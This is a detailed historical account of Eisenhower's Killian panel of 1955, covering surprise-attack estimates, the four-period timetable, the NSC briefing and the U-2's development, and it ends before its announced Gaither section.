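# Eisenhower's outside scientific panels on the Soviet threat: the Killian report of 1955 and the Gaither Report of 1957

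## Why Eisenhower asked outside scientists about surprise attack, 1949–1954

The Killian and Gaither panels were groups of American scientists, engineers and businessmen who secretly advised President Dwight D. Eisenhower on the danger of a Soviet nuclear attack. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the Technological Capabilities Panel, which reported in February 1955. It helped start the U-2 spy plane programme and make American missile development a priority. The lawyer H. Rowan Gaither was the first leader of the Security Resources Panel, which reported on 7 November 1957. It warned that American bombers could be almost defenceless against Soviet missiles by 1959, but that danger had not arisen by then.

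Both panels worked under one small committee of scientists and reported to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy. Neither could give orders. Although Eisenhower was a former five-star general with the whole Pentagon to advise him, he took the problem of surprise attack to professors and company presidents, partly because of how people in Washington thought a nuclear war would start.

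### Bombers, bases and hours of warning

In 1954 the United States would have relied on bombers to fight a nuclear war. Most of them belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, and most of SAC's bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from home without help. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) described the force the Air Force planned to have in 1956. The study came from RAND, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. The planned force had about 1,600 B-47 medium jet bombers, with a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles, and some 300 of the much larger B-36s. In peacetime most of these bombers would stay at 30 bases in the United States, the closest of which was 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, while part of the force took turns at bases overseas.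 Once war began, the medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases and attack from there.

A great deal of striking power stood on a few airfields, and it was slow to launch. In 1953 an NSC subcommittee estimated that SAC needed three to six days before its first strikes. The attack would then move fast, as the title of Moore's *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours* (1954), a Navy captain's memo on a SAC briefing that March, suggests.

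The subcommittee's *Report to the National Security Council by the Special Evaluation Subcommittee*, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, also described a possible Soviet attack. It estimated the Soviet bomber force at about 1,000 Tu-4s, which were comparable to the American B-29 of the Second World War, and the stockpile at 120 atomic bombs in mid-1953 and 300 two years later. A stripped-down Tu-4 could reach any American target on a one-way flight. In the subcommittee's scenario for 1953, 62 Tu-4s would cross the radar line at night and at low altitude, heading for 31 cities and industrial centres. Another 12, painted with American markings, would follow the ordinary airways to the heavy-bomber bases. The subcommittee expected the defences to shoot down about 7 percent of the attackers. Targets on the edge of the country would get roughly 30 minutes' warning, and many SAC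 bases in the interior would get up to four hours.

With an hour or less of warning, SAC could disperse hardly any of its bombers. With two hours it could get 65 percent of its atomic carriers away, and with six hours 85 percent. Both panels would later discuss the remedy, *alert*, which means keeping bombers armed and crewed so that they can take off within the warning time. SAC did not yet do this routinely.

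All of this favoured whoever struck first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors", with surprise as part of its nature. An early essay, since reprinted in *Air Force Magazine*, argues that his remark holds only if the attacker need not fear retaliation. On that view, the main question was how much of SAC would survive a first strike, and expert estimates differed widely. The NSC subcommittee expected an attack to destroy or badly damage 24 percent of the aircraft able to carry atomic bombs in 1953, and 30 percent in 1955, which would leave plenty for heavy retaliation. Wohlstetter and his colleagues expected most of the 1956 force to be seriously damaged on the ground. Early in 1954 a RAND figure of 85 percent was alarming officials, according to the CIA's official history of its spy planes by Pedlow and Welzenbach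 (1992), *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*.

Part of this gap exists because the subcommittee counted Navy and tactical aircraft along with SAC's and looked at slightly earlier years. The rest seems to come from two assumptions. The first was how many bombs the Soviet Union would use on airfields rather than cities. The subcommittee assumed that cities would get the larger share, but nobody in Washington had the evidence to settle the question. The second was whether the bombers had already flown to their overseas bases, which RAND later described as "the most critical soft spot" of those years.

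Missiles would make matters worse. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of about 5,500 miles. An intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) can travel only about 1,500, so the United States would have to station it on an ally's territory or at sea. Neither country had an ICBM in 1954, but that February Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, judged that the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade, and that it would deliver its bombs with "essentially no warning". They thought SAC's planned defences would be "entirely ineffective" against such a weapon, since a plan to fly bombers out of danger would fail if there were no time to fly them. The alternatives were to spread the force over more places beforehand or to *harden* it, meaning to build shelters or silos that withstand a stated blast pressure. Killian was still raising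 dispersal, hardening and better warning with Eisenhower in 1958, according to a *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

### Soviet advances and the shortage of facts

Three Soviet achievements had shaken official confidence by then. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which Pedlow and Welzenbach say was nearly three years earlier than American experts had predicted. The test surprised generals and civilian officials more than it did physicists. According to Rigden's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007), the physicists had said repeatedly that Moscow would have the bomb within five years of the first American test in July 1945. Their accurate prediction gave them little influence with President Harry Truman, who later decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb against the unanimous advice of the Atomic Energy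 Commission's scientific advisers.

In August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen-bomb test, the Soviet Union exploded its own thermonuclear device. Pedlow and Welzenbach rate its solid fuel, lithium deuteride, as more advanced than the American method. The American device of 1952 did use liquid deuterium and was far too bulky to drop from an aircraft, but it was also some 25 times as powerful as the Soviet one, so the Soviet Union was not clearly ahead. Earlier in 1953 the NSC subcommittee had expected no deliverable Soviet thermonuclear weapon before mid-1955. One test did not give the Soviet Union a stockpile, so the estimate could still have been right, but it no longer looked safe to plan on.

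The third shock was a new long-range jet bomber, which an American military attaché saw in 1953 at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow. NATO later named it the Bison. It seemed to match the B-52, which was just going into production in the United States, and it was not based on any American or British design. Soviet pilots flew it at the Moscow May Day air show of 1954, and that summer American magazines ran its picture beside articles about whether Russia was winning the arms race.

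One man's sighting and a parade were weak evidence for estimating how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in two years. The US intelligence agencies gave their agreed judgment on such questions in National Intelligence Estimates, but they had very little information to put in them. The Soviet Union had closed its borders, cutting off nearly all the usual intelligence from agents, travellers and intercepted mail. German prisoners and scientists returning from Soviet captivity could describe where they had worked, but that source was running out. In the late 1940s American aircraft had made brief photographic flights across the Soviet coast, one of which got 450 miles inland, but in April 1950 Soviet fighters began shooting down planes that came near the border. In August 1953 Philip Strong of the CIA told an Air Force panel that the best intelligence on the Soviet interior was still the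 German air force's wartime photography. Those photographs extended no farther east than the Urals, and most stopped at the Volga.

When the NSC subcommittee wrote that the Soviet Union "may have as many as 180 heavy bombers" by mid-1955, it was giving an upper limit that nobody could check. Officials had seen Soviet engineers beat the forecasts, so they had good reason to favor the high figure, but they had no way to find out when it was too high.

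### Outside studies before 1954

The obvious precedent for calling in scientists was their work in the Second World War. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT developed radar, a British invention, into sets small enough to fit in an aircraft and a precision system for aiming guns. It employed more than 4,000 people, including over a fifth of the country's physicists, according to Welzenbach's earlier CIA article, *Science and Technology*. Two men who were involved again in 1954 ran the laboratory. Lee DuBridge, a physicist who later became president of the California Institute of Technology, directed it, and Killian, who was not a scientist, oversaw its administration as assistant to MIT's president.

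In 1951 the Air Force went back to MIT for help because it could not give Strategic Air Command enough information about its targets. It added 15 reconnaissance experts to an air-defence project there. Their work became known as the Beacon Hill study, after the Boston neighbourhood where they worked. Members included the Harvard lens designer James Baker, the physicist Edward Purcell and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid. They spent their weekends in January and February 1952 touring air bases, laboratories and firms. One idea they examined was a flat, blue-tinted airship meant to drift unseen along the Soviet border at 90,000 feet. Their report, finished in June, called for aircraft that could fly in Soviet airspace with a much smaller chance of detection or interception, but the Air Force took a year to start acting on it.

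A separate study of missiles, led by the mathematician John von Neumann, told the Air Force in February 1954 that an ICBM had become practical because thermonuclear warheads were getting light enough for a rocket to carry. Killian evidently considered this study part of his own panel's background, since the summary of his oral history at the Eisenhower Library (1993) lists it among the topics he covered in discussing the panel.

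These studies went to the Air Force, which had asked for them and could ignore them. On paper, scientists could also advise the president. In April 1951 Truman had created a Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that managed the country's preparations during the Korean War. (Pedlow and Welzenbach put this in 1948, which Truman's letter rules out.) The letter, now at the Truman Library, made the committee available to both the head of that office and the president. It asked for independent advice on defence research, including "relevant foreign relations and intelligence matters". Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, and DuBridge, Killian and Oppenheimer were among its founding members.

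Truman never asked the science advisory committee for anything. Rigden writes that its members nearly resigned together, but waited to see whether the next president would use them better. They had some reason for hope. Eisenhower had been president of Columbia University, where he once greeted the physicist Isidor Rabi as one of the university's employees. Rabi told him that the faculty *were* the university, and the two became friends. Rigden dates the scientists' real influence from the autumn of 1957, after the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellite. Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and enlarged it that November, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975). But Rigden's date understates the committee's influence in 1954, when it had the president's attention even though it was still in the mobilisation office.

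### The meeting of 27 March 1954

The committee had already raised surprise attack once, in a report to the new president in March 1953. Trevor Gardner, the assistant for research and development to the Secretary of the Air Force, turned the worry into a study. The CIA's two accounts disagree about what prompted him. According to the 1992 history, the RAND figure of 85 percent alarmed Gardner, who went to DuBridge, by then the committee's chairman, and criticised the committee for ignoring the essential problems. He repeated this to the members, and they decided to approach Eisenhower. According to the earlier article by Welzenbach alone, Eisenhower was worried first, and Gardner heard about it and urged DuBridge to bring some experts to see the president.

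Who asked for the meeting matters a little, because a president may well listen differently to a warning he has requested than to one pressed on him. The White House's list *The President's Appointments* (1954) records that the committee came on Saturday 27 March and that Arthur Flemming, the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, had requested the meeting. That fits the 1992 version somewhat better, though Eisenhower could have been worrying all along. DuBridge, Killian and Rabi attended. Eisenhower told the scientists about the Bison bomber, five weeks before Moscow showed it to the public, and said he feared the Soviet Union might use it in a surprise attack. He said that reducing this risk had high priority, asked for their advice, and then left to play golf.

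An article from MIT dates Eisenhower's request to 1953, two months after he took office, and describes it as a response to a report that covered the Soviet hydrogen bomb. This cannot be right, because the Soviet hydrogen bomb test was still five months away. The article probably conflates the committee's report of March 1953 with the meeting a year later. The appointments list establishes the date of the meeting, and Flemming's recollection is consistent with it. In March 1955 he told the NSC that the panel had grown out of a meeting in the president's office "some months ago", according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

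DuBridge asked Killian to gather the committee members who lived around Boston. They met at MIT on 15 April and proposed a task force to study offensive weapons, continental defence, and intelligence. They wanted the president's express backing before work began.

The Oppenheimer case made April 1954 a bad time to recruit scientists. That month a board of the Atomic Energy Commission opened its hearing on whether he was a security risk. Oppenheimer had served on the Science Advisory Committee from the start, and Rabi and DuBridge both testified for him. At the end of June the commission refused to restore his clearance. Many of his colleagues were disheartened and suspected that his real offence was having given unwelcome advice about the hydrogen bomb. Flemming later assured the NSC that the panel had taken up its work enthusiastically, but he said so in front of Killian and his senior colleagues.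 On 26 July 1954 Eisenhower authorised Killian to recruit and lead a study of "the country's technological capabilities to meet some of its current problems", and over the next weeks Killian signed up some 42 scientists and engineers.

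## How the Killian panel worked and what its report forecast

Killian organised the study around the three subjects the committee members had proposed at MIT in April 1954. Marshall Holloway of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory led Project One, a group of ten that studied American striking power. Leland Haworth of Brookhaven National Laboratory led Project Two, a group of twelve men that studied the defence of North America. Edwin Land led Project Three, on intelligence, which had only six members because Land insisted that any committee he sat on should fit into a taxi. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, ran a separate working group on communications, because a warning of attack had to reach the people who would act on it.

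Killian and the three project leaders sat on a steering committee with DuBridge, the historian James Baxter and General James Doolittle, who had led the 1942 bombing raid on Tokyo. Doolittle was also finishing a separate inquiry for Eisenhower into the CIA's clandestine operations. Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer who later helped lead the Gaither panel, served as a consultant. Welzenbach identifies Doolittle as the deputy director, but the attendance list for the panel's NSC briefing, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, has James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories in that post.

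The panel's members were outsiders only in a loose sense. Holloway's laboratory designed nuclear weapons for the government. Herbert Scoville, in Project Two, worked for the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, and Ruben Mettler, in Project One, came from the staff of an assistant secretary of defense. Four generals and admirals advised the panel. But while they served on it, the members answered through Killian to the president, not to the services whose programmes they were judging.

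Killian wanted his project leaders to work full time. His first choice to lead the intelligence project was Bruce Old, a vice president of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, but the firm did not want to lose Old for several months. Killian then turned to Land, who was on leave from Polaroid and living in Hollywood, where he was advising Alfred Hitchcock on three-dimensional films. The panel's best-known proposal, the U-2, came out of Land's group.

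### Twenty weeks of briefings

The groups worked from 13 September 1954 to 4 February 1955, a little over 20 weeks. They held briefings, conferences and field trips with every major part of the defence and intelligence establishment. MIT puts the number of meetings at 307, while Welzenbach's article gives 507. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Welzenbach himself later gave 307, and 507 looks like a one-digit slip.

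According to Welzenbach, the members learned all of the country's defence and intelligence secrets and the state of every current programme. That may overstate their access, but Killian told the NSC that the agencies' cooperation had been "generous and complete".

Earlier advisers had less access to secret information. In April 1954 James Baker, who had worked on the Beacon Hill study, was chairing an Air Force panel on reconnaissance. He knew that a British aircraft had flown over the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar the year before, but he could not tell his panel because its members lacked the clearance. That September the panel discovered that the Air Force had held a closed competition for a new reconnaissance aircraft without telling it. Baker was now a member of Land's group, which the president had commissioned and which could ask for whatever it wanted.

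Even with security clearances, the panel could learn little about the Soviet Union because the intelligence agencies themselves knew little. Land recalled interviewing the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence and coming "away worried" because they could not answer his group's questions. The panel wrote that "we obtain little significant information from classical covert operations inside Russia".

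Even so, the panel relied on the official estimates of Soviet strength. It acknowledged, in a phrase quoted by MIT, that many of its recommendations depended on "the correctness of the current national intelligence estimates", although it had a low opinion of the evidence behind them. It probably had little choice, since it had only 20 weeks and no sources of its own inside the Soviet Union. Its members could judge whether a missile or a radar would work and roughly how long a competent team would need to build one, but not how many bombers were on Soviet airfields.

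The panel's members evidently knew that someone might be fooling them. One of their recommendations asked for a broader examination of intelligence data, or "some new technique, for the discovery of hoaxes", according to *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

### The four-period timetable

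The panel's 190-page report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, was dated 14 February 1955. For secrecy, the panel left out two proposals that Killian and Land had taken directly to Eisenhower, one for a spy plane and the other for a missile-firing submarine. The report opened with "A Timetable of Change in Our Military Position Relative to Russia", which divided the coming years into four periods.

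| Period | Approximate dates | Balance of strength |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1955 to 1956 or 1957 | The United States has a clear offensive advantage but is very vulnerable to surprise attack. |
| II | 1956 or 1957 to some point between 1958 and 1960 | The American offensive advantage grows, and the country is somewhat less vulnerable to surprise. |
| III | From the end of Period II | The American advantage shrinks. How dangerous this is depends on which side develops its weapons and defences faster. |
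| IV | Possibly within a decade, so by about 1965 | An attack by either side destroys both. |

The panel described its own time as Period I, in which American bombers could do far more damage to the Soviet Union than Soviet bombers could do in return, provided the American bombers got off the ground.

In Period II the United States would be at its strongest. The NSC's Planning Board, which drafted policy papers for the council, later dated this change to about the middle of 1956, when it expected the United States to acquire "the capability to mount a decisive strike," according to the *Memorandum by the NSC Planning Board* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. This implies that until then the country could have hurt the Soviet Union badly but could not have been sure of winning.

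The panel advised the government to think about how to use these good years, and its first general recommendation called for a study of what the timetable meant for policy. Readers could easily have taken this as a hint that the United States should attack while it was ahead. When the NSC discussed the report in August 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was uneasy about the recommendation because he did not want to leave the impression that threats of obliteration governed American foreign policy. Harold Stassen, who was in charge of disarmament policy, replied that the panel meant only that the Soviet leaders would be easier to deal with while they were weaker and knew it, and that nobody was proposing to use the advantage in war. Eisenhower assumed that this was the same as "negotiating from strength". The State Department's Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at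 the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the exchange.

Accounts of the report differ most on Period III. MIT's summary is fairly reassuring, describing a narrower American advantage but better warning of an attack. The panel's own wording, quoted at length in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*, which was prepared for a later briefing, was much darker. The United States would be "in danger of surprise attack and possible defeat" if the Soviet Union acquired multimegaton bombs, each with the force of several million tons of TNT, and adequate means of delivering them before the United States had good warning and defences and had made its own striking force less vulnerable. This "might develop as early as 1958". A weakened United States would also struggle to resist Soviet diplomatic pressure or to apply any of its own.

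These two versions can both be right, because the panel's forecast for Period III was conditional. The period would look like MIT's summary if American warning and defences improved in time, and like Killian's quotation if Soviet bombs and bombers arrived sooner. The forecast also depended on who had the ICBM first. The panel thought that if the United States did, it could keep a position of advantage for as long as the Soviet Union had no ICBM, but that if the Soviet Union did, it "might gain a comparable position". The panel therefore advised the government to get warning, protect the bombers and speed up the missile. Such a forecast is harder to judge afterwards than a flat prediction, because the government was supposed to act on it and so change the result. It was also more useful to Eisenhower, who could see which American programmes would make the difference.

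### Period IV and mutual deterrence

In Period IV, the panel wrote, "an attack by either side would result in mutual destruction". Killian later explained that each country would have enough multimegaton weapons, and good enough means of getting them through the defences of the day, to keep the other from gaining a winning advantage. Complete surprise might still be possible, but it would no longer protect the attacker from retaliation. Once both governments understood this, neither would have a sensible reason to strike.

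Strategists now call this mutual deterrence. In the panel's first two periods, the United States deterred the Soviet Union by being stronger. In Period IV, each country would deter the other, and being somewhat stronger would make no difference. Oppenheimer had already expressed the idea publicly in 1953, when he compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle. The panel put it in a secret forecast to the president, with a rough date, while the United States was still well ahead.

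Mutual deterrence works only if enough of each side's force survives a first strike. The panel's long-term forecast therefore depended on whether forces could survive an attack, which was also its immediate worry about SAC's airfields.

The panel called the stalemate of Period IV "so fraught with danger to the U.S." that the country should push every promising technology to stay in Periods II and III for as long as possible. Many American strategists of the 1960s, by contrast, came to regard secure forces on both sides as a source of stability. The panel's advice is a little hard to reconcile with its warning that Period III could bring defeat. It makes most sense if the members expected the United States to win the races they had described, in which case Period III would be a smaller version of Period II.

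By his later notes, Killian had moved some way towards the newer view. He sought measures that would give "a greater degree of stability in our deterrent position", and he put more emphasis on making retaliation certain than on staying ahead. He also told Eisenhower that neither Period III nor Period IV exactly fitted the situation at the time.

### From forecast to recommendations

The panel put its recommendations into ten pages near the front of the report. Twelve were general. Another 61 were specific, and many of those had several lettered parts. The panel sorted them into five groups, which largely followed the way it had divided its own work:

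- A, with 14 recommendations, dealt with striking power, including missiles, aircraft fuels and the security of SAC.
- B, also with 14, dealt with the defence of North America, from radar lines to civil defence.
- C, with 10, dealt with intelligence.
- D, with 17, dealt with communications equipment.
- E, with 6, dealt with the supply of skilled people to maintain military equipment.

The most important subjects, including the ICBM, appeared in both the general and the specific recommendations. The panel asked the NSC to recognise the Air Force's existing missile programme as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", in the wording given by the Air Force Historical Foundation. Its smaller recommendations included detection equipment at harbour entrances and a review of the three-mile limit of territorial waters, which Eisenhower remarked had come from the range of cannon on sailing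 ships.

Several recommendations were in effect forecasts, because they told defence planners to assume that very large bombs were feasible and that an enemy could smuggle a megaton weapon into the country. The panel declined to guess whether intelligence services would give the United States advance notice of an attack, and recommended that plans allow for both possibilities. This was sensible, because the evidence could not settle the question. The timetable was different because it required the panel to give specific years.

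### The briefing of 17 March 1955

The panel presented its report to the NSC on 17 March 1955 in two sessions. Killian and Land first went to the president's office for a special session on intelligence and covert activities, attended by 15 people. The regular meeting followed at 9:45 in the White House Broadcast Room, with more than 50 people present, including the chiefs of the armed services and J. Edgar Hoover.

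Killian began by saying that the panel did not claim superior judgment and knew that some of its proposals faced many practical difficulties. He, Fisk, DuBridge, Sprague and Land then took the council through the main points. An assistant secretary of the Navy asked whether DuBridge's talk of eventually basing SAC in the United States meant giving up the overseas bases. DuBridge said it did not, and that he was thinking of a time when the country would have better long-range bombers.

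The briefers told Eisenhower that American nuclear weapons were approaching the maximum possible yield and that Soviet weapons were not. Since the United States was so far ahead, he asked whether it should support a proposed moratorium on testing weapons above a certain size, which his advisers had not suggested.

Fisk said no. The United States no longer needed tests to get bigger explosions, but it needed them to adapt its weapons to various military uses, and it could not be sure that the Soviet Union had not already done the same. Eisenhower then asked whether the United States could stop at 100 kilotons, about a quarter of the power of the Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953. If the Soviet Union then tested something larger, the United States would detect it and could use the test in propaganda against Moscow.

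Holloway answered that American restraint would not guarantee Soviet restraint, which missed the point because Eisenhower had asked for a limit that would benefit the United States even if Moscow broke it. Eisenhower then raised a better objection to his own idea. The Soviet Union might learn enough from American tests to stockpile hydrogen bombs without a full-scale test of its own. Holloway firmly believed that Soviet scientists would need exceptional courage to trust such a design. If he was right, the case for a limit grew stronger, since a country that dared not rely on untested bombs would have had to stop developing them or be caught testing. Nobody at the meeting seems to have taken this up.

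Fisk and Holloway came from laboratories with a stake in weapons work, and on this question they gave much the same answer as people in the weapons programme would have given. Eisenhower, the soldier in the conversation, was the one looking for a way to stop. He then suggested a standing panel, with scientists well represented, to advise on what the government could tell the public about nuclear weapons. He also asked whether Killian's panel had found anything wrong with how he had let the military deploy the weapons. Killian, who had looked into this with one other member, called the arrangements first-rate.

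The form of the report made it easy for the council to assign each recommendation to a named department or agency. The council asked each one to report back by about 15 May and to estimate the cost. The Department of Defense got by far the longest list. According to its minutes, the council made this decision at its March meeting, a month after the report came out. Welzenbach dates the order to the day the report came out, and MIT says Eisenhower sent the report to every department on the day it arrived.

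### The dates move

The timetable needed correcting less than six months after the report. At the NSC meeting of 4 August 1955, Sprague said that the panel members concerned had reviewed Period II in the light of recent intelligence and agreed unanimously that it might end nearer the end of 1958 than in 1960.

The report had already allowed for trouble "as early as 1958", so Sprague was moving to the early end of the panel's range. It was still a large change, because if Period II began at the start of 1957, the United States would have about two years at its strongest, when it might have had three or more.

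Sprague said the dates had changed because estimates of Soviet means of delivery had gone up, while estimates of Soviet nuclear weapons had not. The revision therefore came from the intelligence agencies, and the panel had found no mistake in its own engineering judgments. Relying on current estimates was a weakness of the timetable, because its dates had to change whenever the agencies changed their view of Soviet bombers or missiles, whether or not the new view was better founded.

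Eisenhower told the council, "In everything we have placed reliance on the Timetable", and he wanted to hear of any radical change to it without waiting for the next full policy review. The council directed the Planning Board to check the timetable against the latest intelligence. The panel had also recommended another study like its own, but the council postponed a decision until it had progress reports for mid-1956. Meanwhile, government staff, rather than the scientists, were responsible for updating the forecast.

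At the same meeting, Dulles and Eisenhower argued about what Period IV would be like. Dulles expected small wars on the edges of the Soviet bloc to matter more as general war became impossible. Eisenhower doubted that anyone could count on keeping them small, although Korea had stayed limited. He thought weapons were reaching a point where it was no longer worthwhile for military staffs to study general war, and he asked for a social scientist to consider "how long civilization can take these weapons developments". A special panel of scholars and scientists took up the question and reported in November 1956.

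The Planning Board submitted its revised statement of national security policy in February 1956. Like Sprague, it expected marked American superiority to last only "until some time in 1958". Sprague had reported in August 1955 that estimates of Soviet nuclear capability had not risen. On 22 November, the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of about 1.6 megatons. The board now found that Soviet progress in high-yield bombs, missiles and delivery systems had exceeded the estimates of a year earlier.

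## The Killian panel's intelligence proposals: the U-2 and satellites

The dates in the timetable moved because the intelligence agencies kept revising their estimates, which they based on very little evidence. Edwin Land's group of six discovered this almost as soon as it started, when the intelligence chiefs could not answer its questions. The CIA did not impress its members much more. By the end of October 1954 the group had gone well beyond advising. It had picked an aircraft and drafted a plan for flying it over the Soviet Union, and one member was designing the camera.

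The group was well suited to this. James Baker was the country's leading designer of aerial lenses, and Edward Purcell had won the Nobel Prize in physics. Joseph Kennedy was a chemist known for isolating plutonium. The other two were John Tukey, a mathematician, and Allen Latham, an engineer and former treasurer of Polaroid.

### The design the Air Force rejected

The idea for the aircraft came from outside the panel. In March 1953 Major John Seaberg, an Air Force engineer, wrote a specification for a one-man reconnaissance jet that would cruise at 70,000 feet or higher. The best Soviet fighter of the early 1950s struggled to reach 45,000 feet. The Air Force gave study contracts to Bell, Fairchild and Martin. Lockheed was not invited, but one of its managers heard about the competition from a friend in the Pentagon, and the company submitted a design in March 1954.

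Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's leading designer, had designed the CL-282 by putting the wings of a glider on the body of a jet fighter. To save weight he left out the landing gear, so the aircraft would take off from a wheeled dolly and land on skis. The cockpit was unpressurised, and the airframe was less than half as strong as military rules required. The CL-282 became the U-2 in July 1955.

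The generals did not like the design. Curtis LeMay, the commander of SAC, walked out halfway through the briefing, saying that his B-36s could carry cameras if he ever needed pictures from that high up. In June the Air Force formally rejected the design because it had only one engine, was too unusual, and came after the service had committed to a modified Martin bomber. In September the Air Force also ordered 28 of Bell's twin-engined X-16s.

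Pedlow and Welzenbach side with Johnson, but the Air Force's engineers had good reason to question his choice of an unproven engine. Seaberg later told the panel's scientists that the CL-282 would match the Bell and Fairchild designs only if it used the J57 instead, and Lockheed made the change. The objection to a single engine was weaker, because a second engine would add weight without helping the pilot get home from the Soviet Union. Allen Donovan, an aeronautical engineer who advised the Air Force, pointed out that a twin-engined aircraft that lost one engine would have to descend to about 34,000 feet, where Soviet fighters were sure to shoot it down.

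The design's early supporters were civilians. Trevor Gardner, whose worry about surprise attack had helped bring about the panel, showed the drawings to Philip Strong of the CIA in May, and Strong showed them to Land in August. Land had paid little attention when Donovan mentioned a Lockheed design that spring, but when he saw the drawings he telephoned Baker and said, "I think I have the plane you are after."

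### The aircraft and its camera

At 70,000 feet the air is so thin that a jet engine produces only about 6 percent of its sea-level thrust. To stay at that height, an aircraft needs long, narrow wings and very little weight. Johnson's design weighed about 15,000 pounds. The wings held nearly all the fuel, and just three bolts held the tail on. The aircraft was so fragile that he had to add a device to reduce the strain from gusts at lower altitudes.

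The camera was at least as hard to make. From 33,000 feet, existing standard aerial cameras could make out objects about 20 to 25 feet across. At twice that height, they could make out only objects twice as large. The CIA wanted to see objects smaller than ten feet, so the new camera had to be about four times as sharp. Baker had already helped build a camera that could pick out three-inch balls on a golf green from 34,000 feet, but it weighed more than a ton, and the aircraft could carry only 450 pounds of equipment.

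He began by improving the lenses of an existing Air Force camera so that it would be ready when the first aircraft flew. Meanwhile he designed a new one, the B camera, which became the programme's main camera. It took seven pictures from one horizon to the other through a single lens, doing the work of three cameras. It exposed two strips of film side by side, which unwound in opposite directions so that their shifting weight would not unbalance the aircraft. The B camera could resolve 100 lines per millimetre on the film, compared with about 25 for standard cameras.

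The CIA's *Proposal* (1955), a plan for the project dated 6 January, predicted that a single flight in clear weather would photograph a strip of the Soviet Union 200 miles wide. It listed six uses for the pictures, beginning with better estimates of how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could make and deliver. It also predicted that a spotting camera would show people in a street clearly enough to count them. This was too optimistic, at least at first. When engineers tested a camera with a much longer lens in 1957, the aircraft's vibration affected it so badly that they put the camera aside.

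### Why the CIA flew it

Land's group wanted the CIA, rather than the Air Force, to make the flights. It believed that an armed military aircraft over Soviet territory could start a war, and that a civilian pilot in an unarmed, unmarked plane would be less provocative. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, did not want the job. He preferred human agents and disliked taking on projects that belonged to the military. After meeting with him, Land suspected that Dulles thought overflights were not fair play.

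Land and Killian then went over his head and took the proposal to Eisenhower, who asked many hard questions and approved the aircraft's development on condition that it stay clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalry among the services. Welzenbach places this meeting in late October 1954, while the later history by Pedlow and Welzenbach puts it in the first half of November and notes that the exact date is unknown. On 5 November Land sent Dulles a plan to build and deploy the aircraft within 20 months for $22 million, and urged him to assert the CIA's "first right to pioneer in scientific techniques" of intelligence.

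Official approvals then came quickly. On 23 November the heads of the intelligence agencies, writing as the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1954), acknowledged "serious gaps" in what they knew about Soviet ability to launch a nuclear attack, and called aerial photography the most practicable way to fill them. The next day Dulles asked Eisenhower for formal authority. His request, the CIA's *Reconnaissance* (1954), shows that the plan was still unsettled. He wanted to start with a modified British-designed Canberra bomber at about 65,000 feet and follow it with a special aircraft at 70,000. He hoped to find Polish or other foreign pilots. He rated the chance of the Canberra being shot down as "practically nil".

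According to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1954), Eisenhower authorised 30 special aircraft at a cost of about $35 million. Dulles said the CIA could not pay the whole sum without drawing attention to it, and the Defense Department agreed to try to pay much of it. Eight days later Richard Bissell, Dulles's assistant and now the head of the project, asked who was paying, and Dulles told him nobody had mentioned it. Bissell, an economist who had helped run the Marshall Plan, asked the Air Force the same question at the first planning meeting, and everyone in the room looked at him. The CIA paid for the airframes from a reserve fund for covert work and ordered 20 from Lockheed, while the Air Force supplied the engines.

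In 1955 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, tried to get the U-2 back by having the Strategic Air Command take over once the pilots were ready. Eisenhower refused, saying that flights over Russia by men in uniform would legally be an act of war. The distinction was rather weak, because the Air Force, which Bissell later said held "49 percent of the common stock", selected and trained the pilots, plotted the missions and provided about half of the government staff.

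Eisenhower approved the U-2 only ten weeks after the panel's groups began meeting and almost three months before they finished their report. The panel deserves credit for the approval, though hardly for inventing anything, since Seaberg had written down the requirement, Johnson had drawn the aircraft, and Donovan had worked out why it had to be a powered glider. An Air Force panel that Baker chaired and Land belonged to had also come to support the CL-282 by September 1954, but it reported to the service that had already rejected the aircraft, and nothing came of its support. When Land and Killian made much the same case to the president, he approved it, and formal authority followed within weeks.

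Without the Killian panel, the Air Force would probably soon have had a high-flying spy plane anyway. Bell expected to finish its first X-16 in the spring of 1956, less than a year after the date Johnson had promised for his plane. But the X-16 would have been a military aircraft, and Eisenhower was very reluctant to send military aircraft over the Soviet Union. Land's group recognized what intelligence the country lacked and found a way to collect it that Eisenhower could accept. I think finding an acceptable way mattered more than the choice of wing.

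### Hard facts, hoaxes and satellites

The panel could not mention the U-2 in its report of February 1955, but it set out the reasoning behind the aircraft. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published several of the intelligence recommendations along with the CIA's replies. In recommendation C3, the panel asked for more "hard facts" to support the intelligence estimates, and for the most advanced science to help collect them. It wanted better warning of an attack and less danger of "gross overestimation or gross under-estimation of the threat".

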